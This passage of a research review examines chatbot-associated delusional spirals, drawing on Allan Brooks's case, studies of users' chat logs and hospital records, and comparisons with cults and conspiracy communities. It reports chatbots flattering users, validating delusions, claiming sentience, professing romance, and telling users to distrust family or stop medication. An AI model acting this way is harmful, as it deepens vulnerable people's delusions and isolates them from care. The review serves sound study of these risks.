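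The user was still at risk when she was wary and the bot was truthful. The truthful bot misled the wary user more often than the fabricating one did, probably because selected true reports look much like ordinary evidence. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. They also note that Brooks came to suspect ChatGPT of sycophancy but kept spiraling.

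The model proves that a spiral does not require bad reasoning. It is much less informative about how often real people spiral, partly because few people start out giving an outlandish idea a 50 percent chance of being true. A user who gave the false view one chance in a thousand would need 29 net validations to reach 99 percent. She would also voice the true view almost every time, and the sycophantic bot would validate it. The model therefore explains how a suspicion grows stronger better than where it came from.

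The simulated user also gets evidence only from the bot, whereas Brooks had a skeptical brother and, eventually, Gemini. The model represents only what she believes, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out other parts of the problem, such as spending excessive time with a chatbot and withdrawing from other people. Nielsen and Osler argue more broadly that explanations based on sycophancy focus too much on how chatbots confirm particular beliefs.

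The simulated bot keeps no record of its own earlier replies, so if the user voices a doubt, the bot immediately supports it. This omission matters especially in Brooks's case, because he voiced doubts dozens of times and ChatGPT kept supporting the theory.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots say to people in a spiral, using 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users. Some users answered a survey that the researchers had advertised for people harmed by chatbots. Others donated their logs through the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks helped to found. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study describes 19 bad cases and cannot show how common such cases are or how they differ from ordinary heavy use. One person supplied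 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, and five people supplied a single conversation each.

The team, which included a psychiatrist and a psychologist, read samples of the logs and wrote descriptions of 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message against these descriptions. To test its accuracy, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, with three people to each message. Gemini's labels matched the majority's 78 percent of the time. Most of its errors were false alarms. It flagged 116 messages that the majority rejected and missed 8 that the majority accepted.

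Some of the counts are much more reliable than others. The human raters agreed with Gemini on 13 of the 14 messages it marked as chatbot claims of sentience, but on only 4 of the 13 it marked as giving the user or the conversation grand significance. These checks are small, but they suggest that the published figure for grand significance, about 37 percent of chatbot messages, is far too high.

Averaged across the 19 people, 15.5 percent of users' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 29 percent of the chatbots' messages. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21 percent of their messages, and encouraged the user or endorsed the user's views in 65 percent. Chatbots' replies are usually longer than users' messages, which gives a classifier more text in which to detect a delusion, so their higher rate does not prove that they led users into delusions.

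In one of the individual histories, a person writing a screenplay with the chatbot had it play a recurring character, and fell in love with it after it produced love letters. Another person gave the chatbot articles and friends' accounts to test whether it was sentient. Its replies dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". A third came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

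Moore and colleagues also measured how much of a conversation remained after different kinds of message, comparing messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. When the chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50 percent longer. This means only that such messages are more common in long conversations, because halfway through any conversation, the number of messages left equals the number already sent. The comparison cannot establish that romance or claims of sentience keep people talking, and people may well turn to romance because they have been talking for a long time.

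They also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The usual rate covers everyone's conversations, so part of the difference must come from some people having romantic chats and others not.

Of the material the researchers could trace to a model, 81 percent came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-5 supplied about 12 percent and also produced sycophantic and delusional messages. One grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of both models, noted that GPT-5 redirected a user and reinforced the user's delusion in the same sentence.

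### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to try to determine who was influencing whom, which message counts alone can't show. The paper classes a message as delusional if it endorses something impossible or highly implausible and is not a joke, a metaphor or fiction. Such a message could make later delusional messages more likely along four paths: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones.

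For each path, the statistical model keeps a running total *z*. A delusional message adds 1 to the total, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn:

*z*(new) = *e*^(−λ) × (*z*(old) + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ determines the half-life, the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve. A coefficient β converts the total into a change in the log-odds that the next message is delusional. On this scale, influences add together, and an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

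| Path | Coefficient β | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) | Messages whose odds rose at least 7.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

A delusional message from a user makes the chatbot much more likely to endorse a delusion in its next reply, but most of this direct effect is gone by the reply after that. Using the average estimates, if a conversation has contained nothing delusional so far, the chatbot has about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply. One delusional message from the user raises this to 21 percent. If the user then says nothing more of the kind, this direct effect alone would leave the chance at about 9 percent for the following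 reply.

The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longer and builds up. After ten delusional replies in a row, the chance that the next one is delusional is about 77 percent, leaving out the user's influence. Ten delusional messages in a row from the user, without the chatbot's influence on itself, would raise the chance to only 28 percent. In the actual logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest on average. The other three influences were too close together to rank.

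The chatbot's effect on the user was smaller. A user with no earlier delusional messages has about a 5 percent chance of writing one next. A single delusional reply from the chatbot raises this to 8 percent, and a long run of them raises it to about 11 percent. On average, the chatbots still influenced users about as much as the users' own earlier messages did, partly because the chatbots produced delusional messages much more often than users did.

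The finding about self-influence should be treated with caution because Mehta and colleagues' statistical model allows the starting chance of a delusional message to differ between people, but not between one person's conversations. If somebody discussed a secret theory of physics in one chat and dinner recipes in another, delusional replies would cluster in the first chat even if no reply influenced the next, and the clustering would appear in their model as self-influence. Standing instructions could have the same effect. One of the 19 users pasted the same text into many conversations to restore the chatbot's supposed personality.

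Still, the finding fits how chatbots work, since a model's previous replies are part of the context for its next one. This would also explain why ChatGPT didn't switch sides when Brooks raised doubts, as the bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation would have done. Flattery may have contributed too, since few people want to hear that their discovery is worthless. But if consistency with earlier replies is important, training a chatbot to agree less with its users will not be enough to stop a spiral that is already under way, because the chatbot must also be able to contradict what it has already said.

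### Do chatbots cause delusions or only give them a subject?

A chatbot's influence would matter little to people who would have become deluded anyway. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that people with psychosis have long built their delusions from the media around them, and that chatbots are the latest example. Patients once believed that the radio or television was sending them messages. More recently, *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* reports that patients in one clinical group thought their smartphones were reading their thoughts, though few psychiatrists would say that the phones had made them ill.

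Carlbring and Andersson don't take this view in its strongest form, which is that the delusion would have started at the same time and been just as severe without the chatbot. They accept that a chatbot, unlike a film, answers back and so can more easily go along with a delusion. A television could not reply when a viewer asked whether the newsreader was talking to him.

Heavy chatbot use among people who become deluded is weak evidence against the strong view, because the illness may come before the heavy use. In the survey *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, people at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI several times a day. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a paper on possible mechanisms, calls it "equally plausible" that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive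 use, which then makes the condition worse.

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots merely echo their users. If they do, the chatbot's replies should not improve predictions of what a user writes next beyond what the user's own earlier messages allow. When the researchers refitted their model without the path from chatbot to user, it predicted users' messages significantly worse. Economists call this kind of predictive relationship Granger causality. It is better evidence than a simple correlation because it takes account of which message came first.

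It still doesn't show that the replies changed anyone's mind. A user in the early stages of mania might draw extravagant replies from the chatbot and then, as the mania worsens, write extravagant messages that they would have written regardless of the replies. Errors in the labels could also create a false effect. The classifier missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If it misses a user's hint at a belief but catches the chatbot spelling that belief out, and the user then states it openly, the labels will make it look as if the chatbot raised the belief first.

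All 19 people in the study had delusional conversations, so there is no comparison group, such as similar people who talked to a less agreeable chatbot. The model also resets its running totals to zero at the start of each conversation, so it does not track how a belief grows over weeks. At best, the study is evidence that chatbots help delusional talk continue within a conversation. It does not show whether any of the 19 would otherwise have stayed well.

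The review *Characterizing the spiral* finds that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care and found few cases of AI-related psychosis. In 61 percent of those cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis (Dolan, 2026, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*). Chatbots may have helped bring on some of these episodes, but every psychotic illness has a first episode, and these patients may just have happened to be using chatbots when theirs began.

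An experiment could separate the two explanations, but no ethics board would let researchers try to make people deluded. Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory can measure persuasion, but not whether someone becomes ill. In a safer experiment, a company could give a less sycophantic model to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how many people in each half had delusional conversations. Because such cases are rare, only a company with a very large number of users could run it.

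A chatbot's effect may also differ by the stage of a delusion. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may make a mild delusional belief firmer and more absorbing. This could happen even if the belief would have arisen without a chatbot. In that case, a safeguard that interrupted the conversation could spare someone weeks of illness, but it would do little to reduce the number of people who fall ill.

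## How the two kinds of spiral compare, and who is affected

Allan Brooks and the converts Lofland and Stark studied all heard agreement from someone or something they had grown attached to. Other similarities are less certain, because researchers have mostly studied groups and chatbots separately and with different methods. The last column of the table rates the evidence for each comparison as strong, thin or absent.

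| | Group-driven spiral | Chatbot spiral | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of agreement | Other believers, often friends | One program replying to the user's own words | Strong for both |
| Authority | A leader, senior members or the group's own research | Apparent knowledge and a confident tone | Thin for chatbots |
| Tailoring | Recruiters adapt to the newcomer, but the doctrine changes little | The belief itself can grow out of the user's remarks | Strong that chatbots adapt, thin on how much it matters |
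| Speed | Often months | Days or weeks in many reported cases | Thin |
| Isolation | Some groups cut outside ties, but many conspiracy communities do not | Many users withdraw from other people | Thin on what causes what |
| Identity | One of the few who understand | Discoverer, prophet or chosen partner | Thin |
| Visibility to others | Meetings, new friends and public posts | Private unless the user shares it | Absent, apart from anecdotes |
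| Cost of leaving | Home, friends and family in high-control groups, little in many forums | A companion and a special role | Strong for high-control groups, thin for chatbots |

The biggest difference is probably that a chatbot tailors the belief to the user. Moon's early American followers learned much the same doctrine whatever had drawn them in, but chronoarithmics grew out of Brooks's own remark about mathematics. In Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler says she has no cult in her pocket to agree with her, but she does have Claude. She adds that people who reinforce someone's false belief still have their own view of the world. A friend in a group may get bored, quarrel with the leader or let slip a doubt. The friend may also phone when someone stops turning up, which a chatbot generally doesn't do.

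The evidence on authority comes mainly from journalism. Miles Klee, a Rolling Stone reporter interviewed in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, thinks people ask chatbots about God and the meaning of life partly because they see chatbots as objective and all-knowing. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 3,500 people in 10 countries in which 90 percent rated GPT-4o as intelligent, but people can rate a chatbot as intelligent without believing it when it calls them a prophet.

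Chatbot spirals seem to develop faster than group-driven belief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on testing chatbots for safety, describes users who drift toward delusions over days or weeks. One woman told Klee that her husband became almost unrecognizable within a few weeks of starting to use a chatbot, whereas one of the women in Lofland and Stark's study took 11 months to move into the communal house. However, fast cases make better news stories, and some people join groups after a weekend. It is also hard to say when a chatbot spiral starts. Brooks, for example, had used ChatGPT for about two years before he asked about pi.

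Isolation can come before heavy chatbot use as well as after it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. When he was first referred for treatment, he was already withdrawn and believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His parents noticed him becoming more secretive. Relatives of chatbot users often see few other signs, whereas a convert's family might meet the new friends or find a leaflet.

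Some users go public. KQED describes a woman who posted a 25-part story on TikTok about falling in love with her psychiatrist. Hundreds of thousands of people watched each day, and her chatbots called her "the Oracle". Even a private chatbot spiral usually leaves a complete written record, which few groups do. A family may therefore know less during a chatbot spiral than if their relative had joined a group, but be able to reconstruct much more afterwards.

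### Missing voices and distrusted voices

An isolated believer may never hear disagreement, or may hear it and dismiss it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats these as separate problems with different remedies.

An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone who gets the news from friends will miss whatever those friends ignore, though they have no reason to distrust anyone else. In an echo chamber, members trust insiders far more than outsiders, and to belong they must share beliefs that justify this difference in trust. New information can end an epistemic bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts control all outsiders, and that these outsiders will call the group's members lunatics. When outsiders do so, the prediction comes true and the followers trust their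 leader more.

Something similar happened with Pizzagate, the theory that powerful Democrats ran a child sex ring from a Washington pizzeria. A believer named Edgar Welch entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no child slaves and surrendered to police. Other members of his online forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

A chatbot spiral can start as a bubble without anyone excluding anybody, because the user keeps asking the same source. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a person who reads several copies of one newspaper and treats each copy as further confirmation of the headline. Brooks's fifty reality checks had much the same flaw, since he asked ChatGPT every time.

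Some chatbots have also given users reasons to distrust other people. ChatGPT told Brooks that his brother had not been there for the whole process. According to the newsletter *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose chatbot contradicted medical advice. These are individual cases, and one is an unproven complaint, so they can't show how often this happens.

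Even so, Brooks's distrust had limits. He discounted his brother but accepted a contrary answer from Gemini, which a well-established echo chamber would have taught him to distrust too. Nguyen's cult followers learn to dismiss critics before they meet any, whereas ChatGPT gave Brooks a reason to dismiss his brother only after he mentioned his brother's concern. His spiral is best described as a bubble that had begun to develop an echo chamber's distrust of outsiders. People in a spiral like his may consider an outside view more fairly early on, before the chatbot has given them reasons to reject it.

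### Is a chatbot a cult of one?

*Part Two*, an episode of the podcast Behind the Bastards, claims that chatbots can inadvertently recreate the dynamics of a cult leader. Two well-known checklists offer a way to test this. The older is by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who published eight signs of "totalism" in 1961 after studying Chinese Communist thought reform.

- Milieu control is control over what members see, hear and say. A chatbot can fill the hours a user gives it, but it can't block a phone call or another website. The fit is poor.
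- In mystical manipulation, leaders stage events so that they seem spontaneous or fated. The patient in *You’re Not Crazy*, who believed she could reach her dead brother, received a message about a door waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm". It had the mystical tone, but nobody had planned it. The fit is partial.
- The demand for purity makes members feel guilty for failing to meet an impossible standard. Chatbots in spirals mostly praise their users. The fit is poor.
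- Groups that practice a cult of confession require members to reveal their faults and can use these against them. Users tell chatbots intimate things, and the software may store them, but nobody demands it. The fit is poor.
- A sacred science is a doctrine that claims scientific proof and that nobody may question. ChatGPT reported simulations in support of Brooks's theory, yet Brooks could question it as often as he liked. The fit is partial.
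- Loaded language is jargon that takes the place of thought. "Chronoarithmics" is a good example.
- When a group puts doctrine over person, it reinterprets members' experience to suit its teaching. Brooks objected that he had not finished high school, and ChatGPT turned this into an advantage. The fit is good.
- The dispensing of existence is a group's claim to decide whose lives count. Brooks's case contains nothing like it.

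The good matches concern how a belief explains things. Most of the poor ones require somebody to watch members, make demands and punish them.

The BITE model, by the American cult expert Steven Hassan, covers control of behavior, information, thought and emotion. According to the blog justNICE, Hassan thinks it applies to authoritarian relationships and systems as well as groups, as long as they recruit and keep people through deception and undue influence.

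ChatGPT influenced Brooks's behavior, thinking and emotions and the information he received, but it had little means of enforcing anything. A group that controls behavior may decide where members live and what happens to their wages. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to contact security agencies and sent Micky Small to meet a soulmate, but either of them could have refused without punishment. It told them both falsehoods but could not stop them from reading anything else. It gave Brooks a vocabulary and an answer to every doubt, though it never forbade him to doubt. It also flattered him and then alarmed him about surveillance. He did not face the threat of expulsion, which gives many groups much of their hold over members.

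One objection to the comparison that doesn't depend on a checklist is that a cult is an organization, with roles, rules and people who carry out orders, and a chatbot isn't. A defender can correctly reply that an abusive partner can control someone without an organization. But an abusive partner can check a phone or withhold money, so the example doesn't settle whether a chatbot controls anyone.

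Another objection is that a cult leader wants money, sex or obedience, while a chatbot wants nothing. But its maker does have interests, and ChatGPT recommended that Brooks buy a subscription in the first week of his theory. An interest in keeping customers could help explain why the product is agreeable, but it can't explain why a company would want anyone to believe in chronoarithmics or write to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about it. The podcast's version of the claim avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require intent. Intent still matters in practice, because a leader who profits from a doctrine will defend it against correction, whereas a company can retrain a model and may want to, if only to avoid lawsuits.

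Some also make the strong point that a chatbot user has no fellow members to lose. Nobody shunned Brooks, for example, when he stopped believing. But some users may lose what feels like a companion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Osler recalls that after OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic with GPT-5, users complained that it felt lobotomized. Such a loss can hurt, but it doesn't take away anyone's home or family, as leaving a communal group can.

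The phrase "cult of one" fairly describes how some chatbot spirals feel to the people in them, but it is misleading as an explanation because it suggests a controller who watches and punishes them.

The checklists also have weaknesses. Nguyen notes that many mental health professionals accept an account of cult indoctrination that draws on Lifton, while some sociologists and scholars of religion regard it as a way to discredit and repress minority religions. justNICE calls Hassan's 2020 doctoral dissertation the first empirical validation of BITE, a model Hassan created himself. Neither list has an obvious cutoff. Monks keep set hours, make confessions and have their own vocabulary, but most people would not call a monastery a cult. A long chat log makes the problem worse, because anyone who searches a million words for a match to each item will probably find one.

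### Shared delusions, solitary believers and spiralism

Folie à deux, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to another, usually when the two live closely together and see few others. In the classic account, one person is ill and the other adopts the belief, then often gives it up once the two are apart. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that a "digital folie à deux" may be the closest existing analogy for AI-associated psychosis, but doubt that it fully describes it.

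It is hard to say who plays which role in this analogy, because a chatbot has no illness and no delusion to pass on before the conversation starts. The 19-year-old patient brought his own coded messages, so he resembles the person who was ill first, and the analogy gives little reason to expect that leaving the chatbot would cure him. Brooks's theory took shape during the conversation, so he is more like the person who catches the belief. If the analogy holds, a break from the chatbot should help people like Brooks much more than people like the 19-year-old.

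Solitary conspiracy believers, who have neither a group nor a chatbot, may read, watch videos and work out a theory alone. Klee says he prefers these old-fashioned believers to people who have a chatbot do this work. The solitary believer's sources can still be badly one-sided. Nguyen gives the example of a person who chooses advisers because they favor the Paleo diet, then takes their agreement as evidence for it. A reader who picks only books that blame the CIA makes the same mistake.

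Unlike a book, ChatGPT repeatedly answered Brooks's latest objection. This suggests that having a source that responds is more distinctive of chatbot spirals than being alone with a belief. Research on solitary believers is little help in testing this idea. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a finding that people who use social media more express more conspiracy beliefs, but only if they were already inclined to see conspiracies behind events.

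Spiralism mixes the two kinds of spiral. Adele Lopez, who wrote about it on the forum LessWrong in 2025, noticed that users of different chatbots were reporting the same mystical words, such as "recursion" and "resonance", and above all the same image of a spiral. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that these users gathered on Reddit and Discord to share and decode their chatbots' messages. Lopez found that chatbot personas that used this language could appear in most chatbots but arose unprompted only in GPT-4o.

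Finding strangers with the same symbols is much weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because many of the messages came from the same model, and other chatbots learned from similar text. Someone who has had such a conversation may still mistake the match for independent confirmation, like the man in Wittgenstein's example who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that what it says is true.

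It is less clear whether the communities do much to keep the belief going. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) cites reporting by The Verge that many spiralist accounts drew little or no response from other people. If so, most of these users were still in chatbot spirals and had almost no audience for their posts about them. Lopez rejects the word "cult", arguing that the AI systems aren't coordinating and that people are organizing themselves. But people can also organize themselves into a high-control group. Whether any spiralist community became one would depend on how it treated members who wanted to leave.

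### Who is affected

The largest collection of personal accounts comes from a web form run by Brooks's support group, the Human Line Project. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. People who said they had been harmed wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. The median age of those affected was 35, and 13 were under 18. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT. The most common reason for using a chatbot was companionship, at 20 percent, closely followed by creativity or leisure and by emotional support.

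Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports. In nearly half of these, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, and the most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious. Many reports described serious harm, including job loss in 17 percent and four deaths by suicide. The delusion counts are approximate, because the two raters agreed on only 71 percent of reports before a third rater settled their disagreements.

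Two of the percentages depend heavily on who wrote the report. Isolation appears in 57 percent of all reports, but the share was 54 percentage points higher among relatives and friends than among the people affected. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about isolation, which probably raised the figure. Relatives may also notice withdrawal that the person does not. Previous mental illness appears in 32 percent of all reports, with 55 percent among people writing about themselves and 9 percent among relatives and friends. The form for relatives and friends had no question about it, so the overall figure is likely too low.

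Hospital records give a different picture because clinicians, not volunteers, decide what goes into them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched Vanderbilt patients' notes for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use seemed to have made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013 percent of those who had received mental health care there. Seventeen of the 28 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 other patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless uses, such as looking up recipes.

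People having a first psychotic episode may already have had other mental health problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on symptoms in three previously healthy people. The numbers are small and the rating system lacks clinical validation, but the findings suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. This is a narrower claim than saying that chatbots make healthy people psychotic.

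A similar search in Denmark covered the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, mainly by worsening delusions, though some had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls these cases the "tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what staff had written down. He is probably right that it missed cases, but the records can't show how many. The study also found patients using chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms.

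OpenAI, which has the widest view of ChatGPT use, estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. The 38 out of 54,000 psychiatric patients with any recorded harm over nearly three years also come to about 0.07 percent, but the match is a coincidence. OpenAI's figure covers ChatGPT users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever caused them.

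OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms could account for much of its figure. Suppose that in every 10,000 users, one really showed such signs, and the detection system flagged that person along with six others who didn't. It would report a rate of 0.07 percent, and six out of seven people flagged would be false alarms. The system could also miss people whose delusions sound like ordinary fiction or physics, which would lower the figure.

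### Why there is no rate of harm, and what might protect people

To work out how often chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to know how many people used them, how many of those users became deluded, and how many would have become deluded anyway. The 185 reports come from people who chose to report harm, so they leave out users who weren't harmed. The hospital studies count patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI counts users, but some of them have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and would show symptoms with or without ChatGPT. None of these sources includes a comparison group to show what would have happened without the chatbot.

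For the same reason, most claims about protective factors in chatbot spirals are conjecture. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review, lists socially isolated patients among those who may be vulnerable, but it bases this on an expert commentary that did not measure chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* calls its account of how vulnerability and chatbot use interact "provisional".

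Close relationships are the most plausible protection, because a spouse's disapproval stopped one student in Lofland and Stark's study from joining. But Brooks carried on even though his brother objected. In Morrin and colleagues' data, 31 of the people affected were married and only eight were recorded as single. These counts don't show that marriage is a risk, because most reports gave no relationship status and 27 were written by partners, so those reports could only describe people in relationships.

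Knowing about sycophancy probably helps somewhat, since the wary user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation did better than the trusting one. Researchers don't yet know whether it protects real people over weeks of conversation. Regular sleep might also help. Loss of sleep appears in 16 percent of the 185 reports, but it can be an early symptom of mania as well as a cause of further trouble, and reports written afterwards seldom make clear which came first.

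Dated chat logs could show whether sleepless nights or strange beliefs came first. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, psychiatrists there and scientists at Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment histories. To find out what protects people, they would also need logs from similar people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well.

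## How people leave conspiracy communities and high-control groups

Leaving is common, even in groups known for holding on to people, as Eileen Barker's figures on the Unification Church showed. In a 2014 survey, 66 percent of Americans who had grown up as Jehovah's Witnesses no longer identified with the faith (Ransom, Monk and Heim, *Grieving the Living*, 2021). The question is why some members leave while others who are just as unhappy stay.

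### Push factors, pull factors and barriers

A push factor is an experience inside a group that drives a member out, such as a quarrel with the leader. A pull factor is something outside the group that attracts the member, such as a job or a marriage. Barriers make leaving hard, whatever the member thinks of the group. For example, a woman who can no longer stand her church's services faces barriers to leaving if her children and employer belong to it.

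Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan (2014), in *Turning away from terrorism*, reviewed research on people who leave terrorist groups, crime, new religions and ordinary jobs. They found lists of pushes and pulls useful but limited, because a list can't explain why the same disappointment makes one member leave and another stay. To fill the gap they borrowed a formula that the psychologist Caryl Rusbult had first tested on couples and friends:

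Commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments

Satisfaction is high when the rewards of belonging outweigh the drawbacks by more than the member expected. Alternatives are what life outside offers. Investments are what the member would lose by leaving, including friends and years of effort. Pushes lower satisfaction, pulls improve the alternatives, and most barriers count as investments. A member can therefore be miserable but highly committed if everyone they love is inside and they see nothing better outside.

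A pooled analysis of 52 studies with 11,582 participants supports the formula. Its variables explained more than two-thirds of the variation in commitment, and commitment predicted who stayed. Most of the research behind the formula concerns relationships, jobs, schools and hobbies, so applying it to cults is largely an analogy, though Rusbult also tested it on abusive relationships.

The formula describes a person's position at one moment. The standard source on how leaving unfolds is the sociologist Helen Ebaugh, who interviewed 185 people who had given up a role, including former spouses, clergy and convicts. In her account, people first have doubts, often before they can say what is wrong. They then weigh other ways to live and may try them out. A turning point follows, often with an outward sign such as a letter of resignation, and many people then feel rootless. Finally, they have to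 build an identity as an "ex". Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan object that no study has confirmed that people go through these stages in order. Ebaugh also warned that people looking back may give tidy reasons for an emotional decision.

The sociologist Stuart Wright found that defections from new religions began similarly. Something makes the group's claims stop seeming coherent to the member, who then turns to other people, such as family or colleagues, to judge what is normal. Many defectors said the group had not met their hopes, and they often planned their departures over many months. Janet Jacobs interviewed former members of 17 new religions and found that sustained contact with outsiders was associated with leaving. The contact may have helped them leave, or people who were already leaving may have got back in touch.

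Problems inside a group (push factors) seem to matter more than attractions outside it (pull factors) in people's decisions to leave, at least in memoirs. Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Why They Leave*, analyzed 87 autobiographical accounts of involvement in terrorism and found that the writers more often gave push factors a large role in their decision. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the most prominent push factors were disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, its leaders, its other members and the writer's own daily tasks, and to some extent burnout. A person can have all of these complaints and still believe in the cause.

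Memoirs probably exaggerate the importance of pushes, because being betrayed by leaders makes a better story than wanting a salary and reflects better on the writer. People who remain in terrorist groups also rarely publish their life stories, so memoirs are little help in estimating how many members felt the same disappointments and stayed. Some studies include current members, such as *The Disengagement of Indonesian Jihadists* (2017), which draws on fieldwork with fifty current and former members of extremist groups, but most research on exit relies on people who have left.

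### Leaving first, disbelieving later

The sociologist David Bromley found that former members of new religions often kept the doctrine after they left, although people often assume that members stop believing first. James Aho, who also studied such defections, thought the typical defector cuts ties with the group and then loses the belief because nobody nearby supports it any more.

Ransom and colleagues interviewed six former Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain, some of whom lost their faith before leaving and some after. Joanne was a firm believer when elders expelled her in 2013 for sex outside marriage, and she meant to go back. She came to hate the religion only after her mother and two of her children had shunned her. Elders expelled Sue a few days after her wedding because they did not recognize her husband's divorce. She won readmission, lost her faith and then resigned.

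Former members asked "Why did you leave?" may therefore give reasons for two different events. They may also draw on ideas they have picked up since leaving. Sophie, another of the six, said that she now mixes with "other cult survivors" online and uses critical thinking to critique her old religion. Her new account may well be truer than the one she learned as a Witness, but she learned it after she left, much as the Buddhist converts learned to see their earlier lives as miserable after they converted.

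Relatives offer a partial check on believers' own accounts. The family members whose posts Doan and colleagues analyzed could describe changes in behavior that a QAnon follower might forget or leave out. Their posts are less useful for learning about private doubts, which a believer has good reason to hide from a family waiting to hear them.

### Doubt among former conspiracy believers

For *Learning from the Ex-Believers*, Engel, Phadke and Mitra (2023) interviewed people (15, according to a reader's summary of the paper) who had between them believed and given up more than 12 conspiracy theories. Some became disillusioned after they noticed inconsistencies in the theories, others because of toxic behavior in the places where believers met. The second reason resembles the terrorists' complaints about their comrades, and people can become disillusioned this way while still believing the theory.

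Perry and DeDeo suggest that losing interest in the explanations may matter more online, where members have fewer personal ties to keep them there. This is a reasonable guess, but they studied how people settled into a forum and did not test why anyone left.

The most detailed interviews come from the smallest study. In *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025) interviewed four people who had left online communities devoted to ideas such as a flat Earth or a government plot behind the September 11 attacks. They approached nine people, but two refused out of suspicion and three agreed and then withdrew.

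All four said they had never completely believed. One recalled getting nervous in arguments because "I knew that my argument wasn't good on some level". Matthias and colleagues conclude that every member of these communities has a little doubt, and that anyone who wants to change a believer's mind only has to find it.

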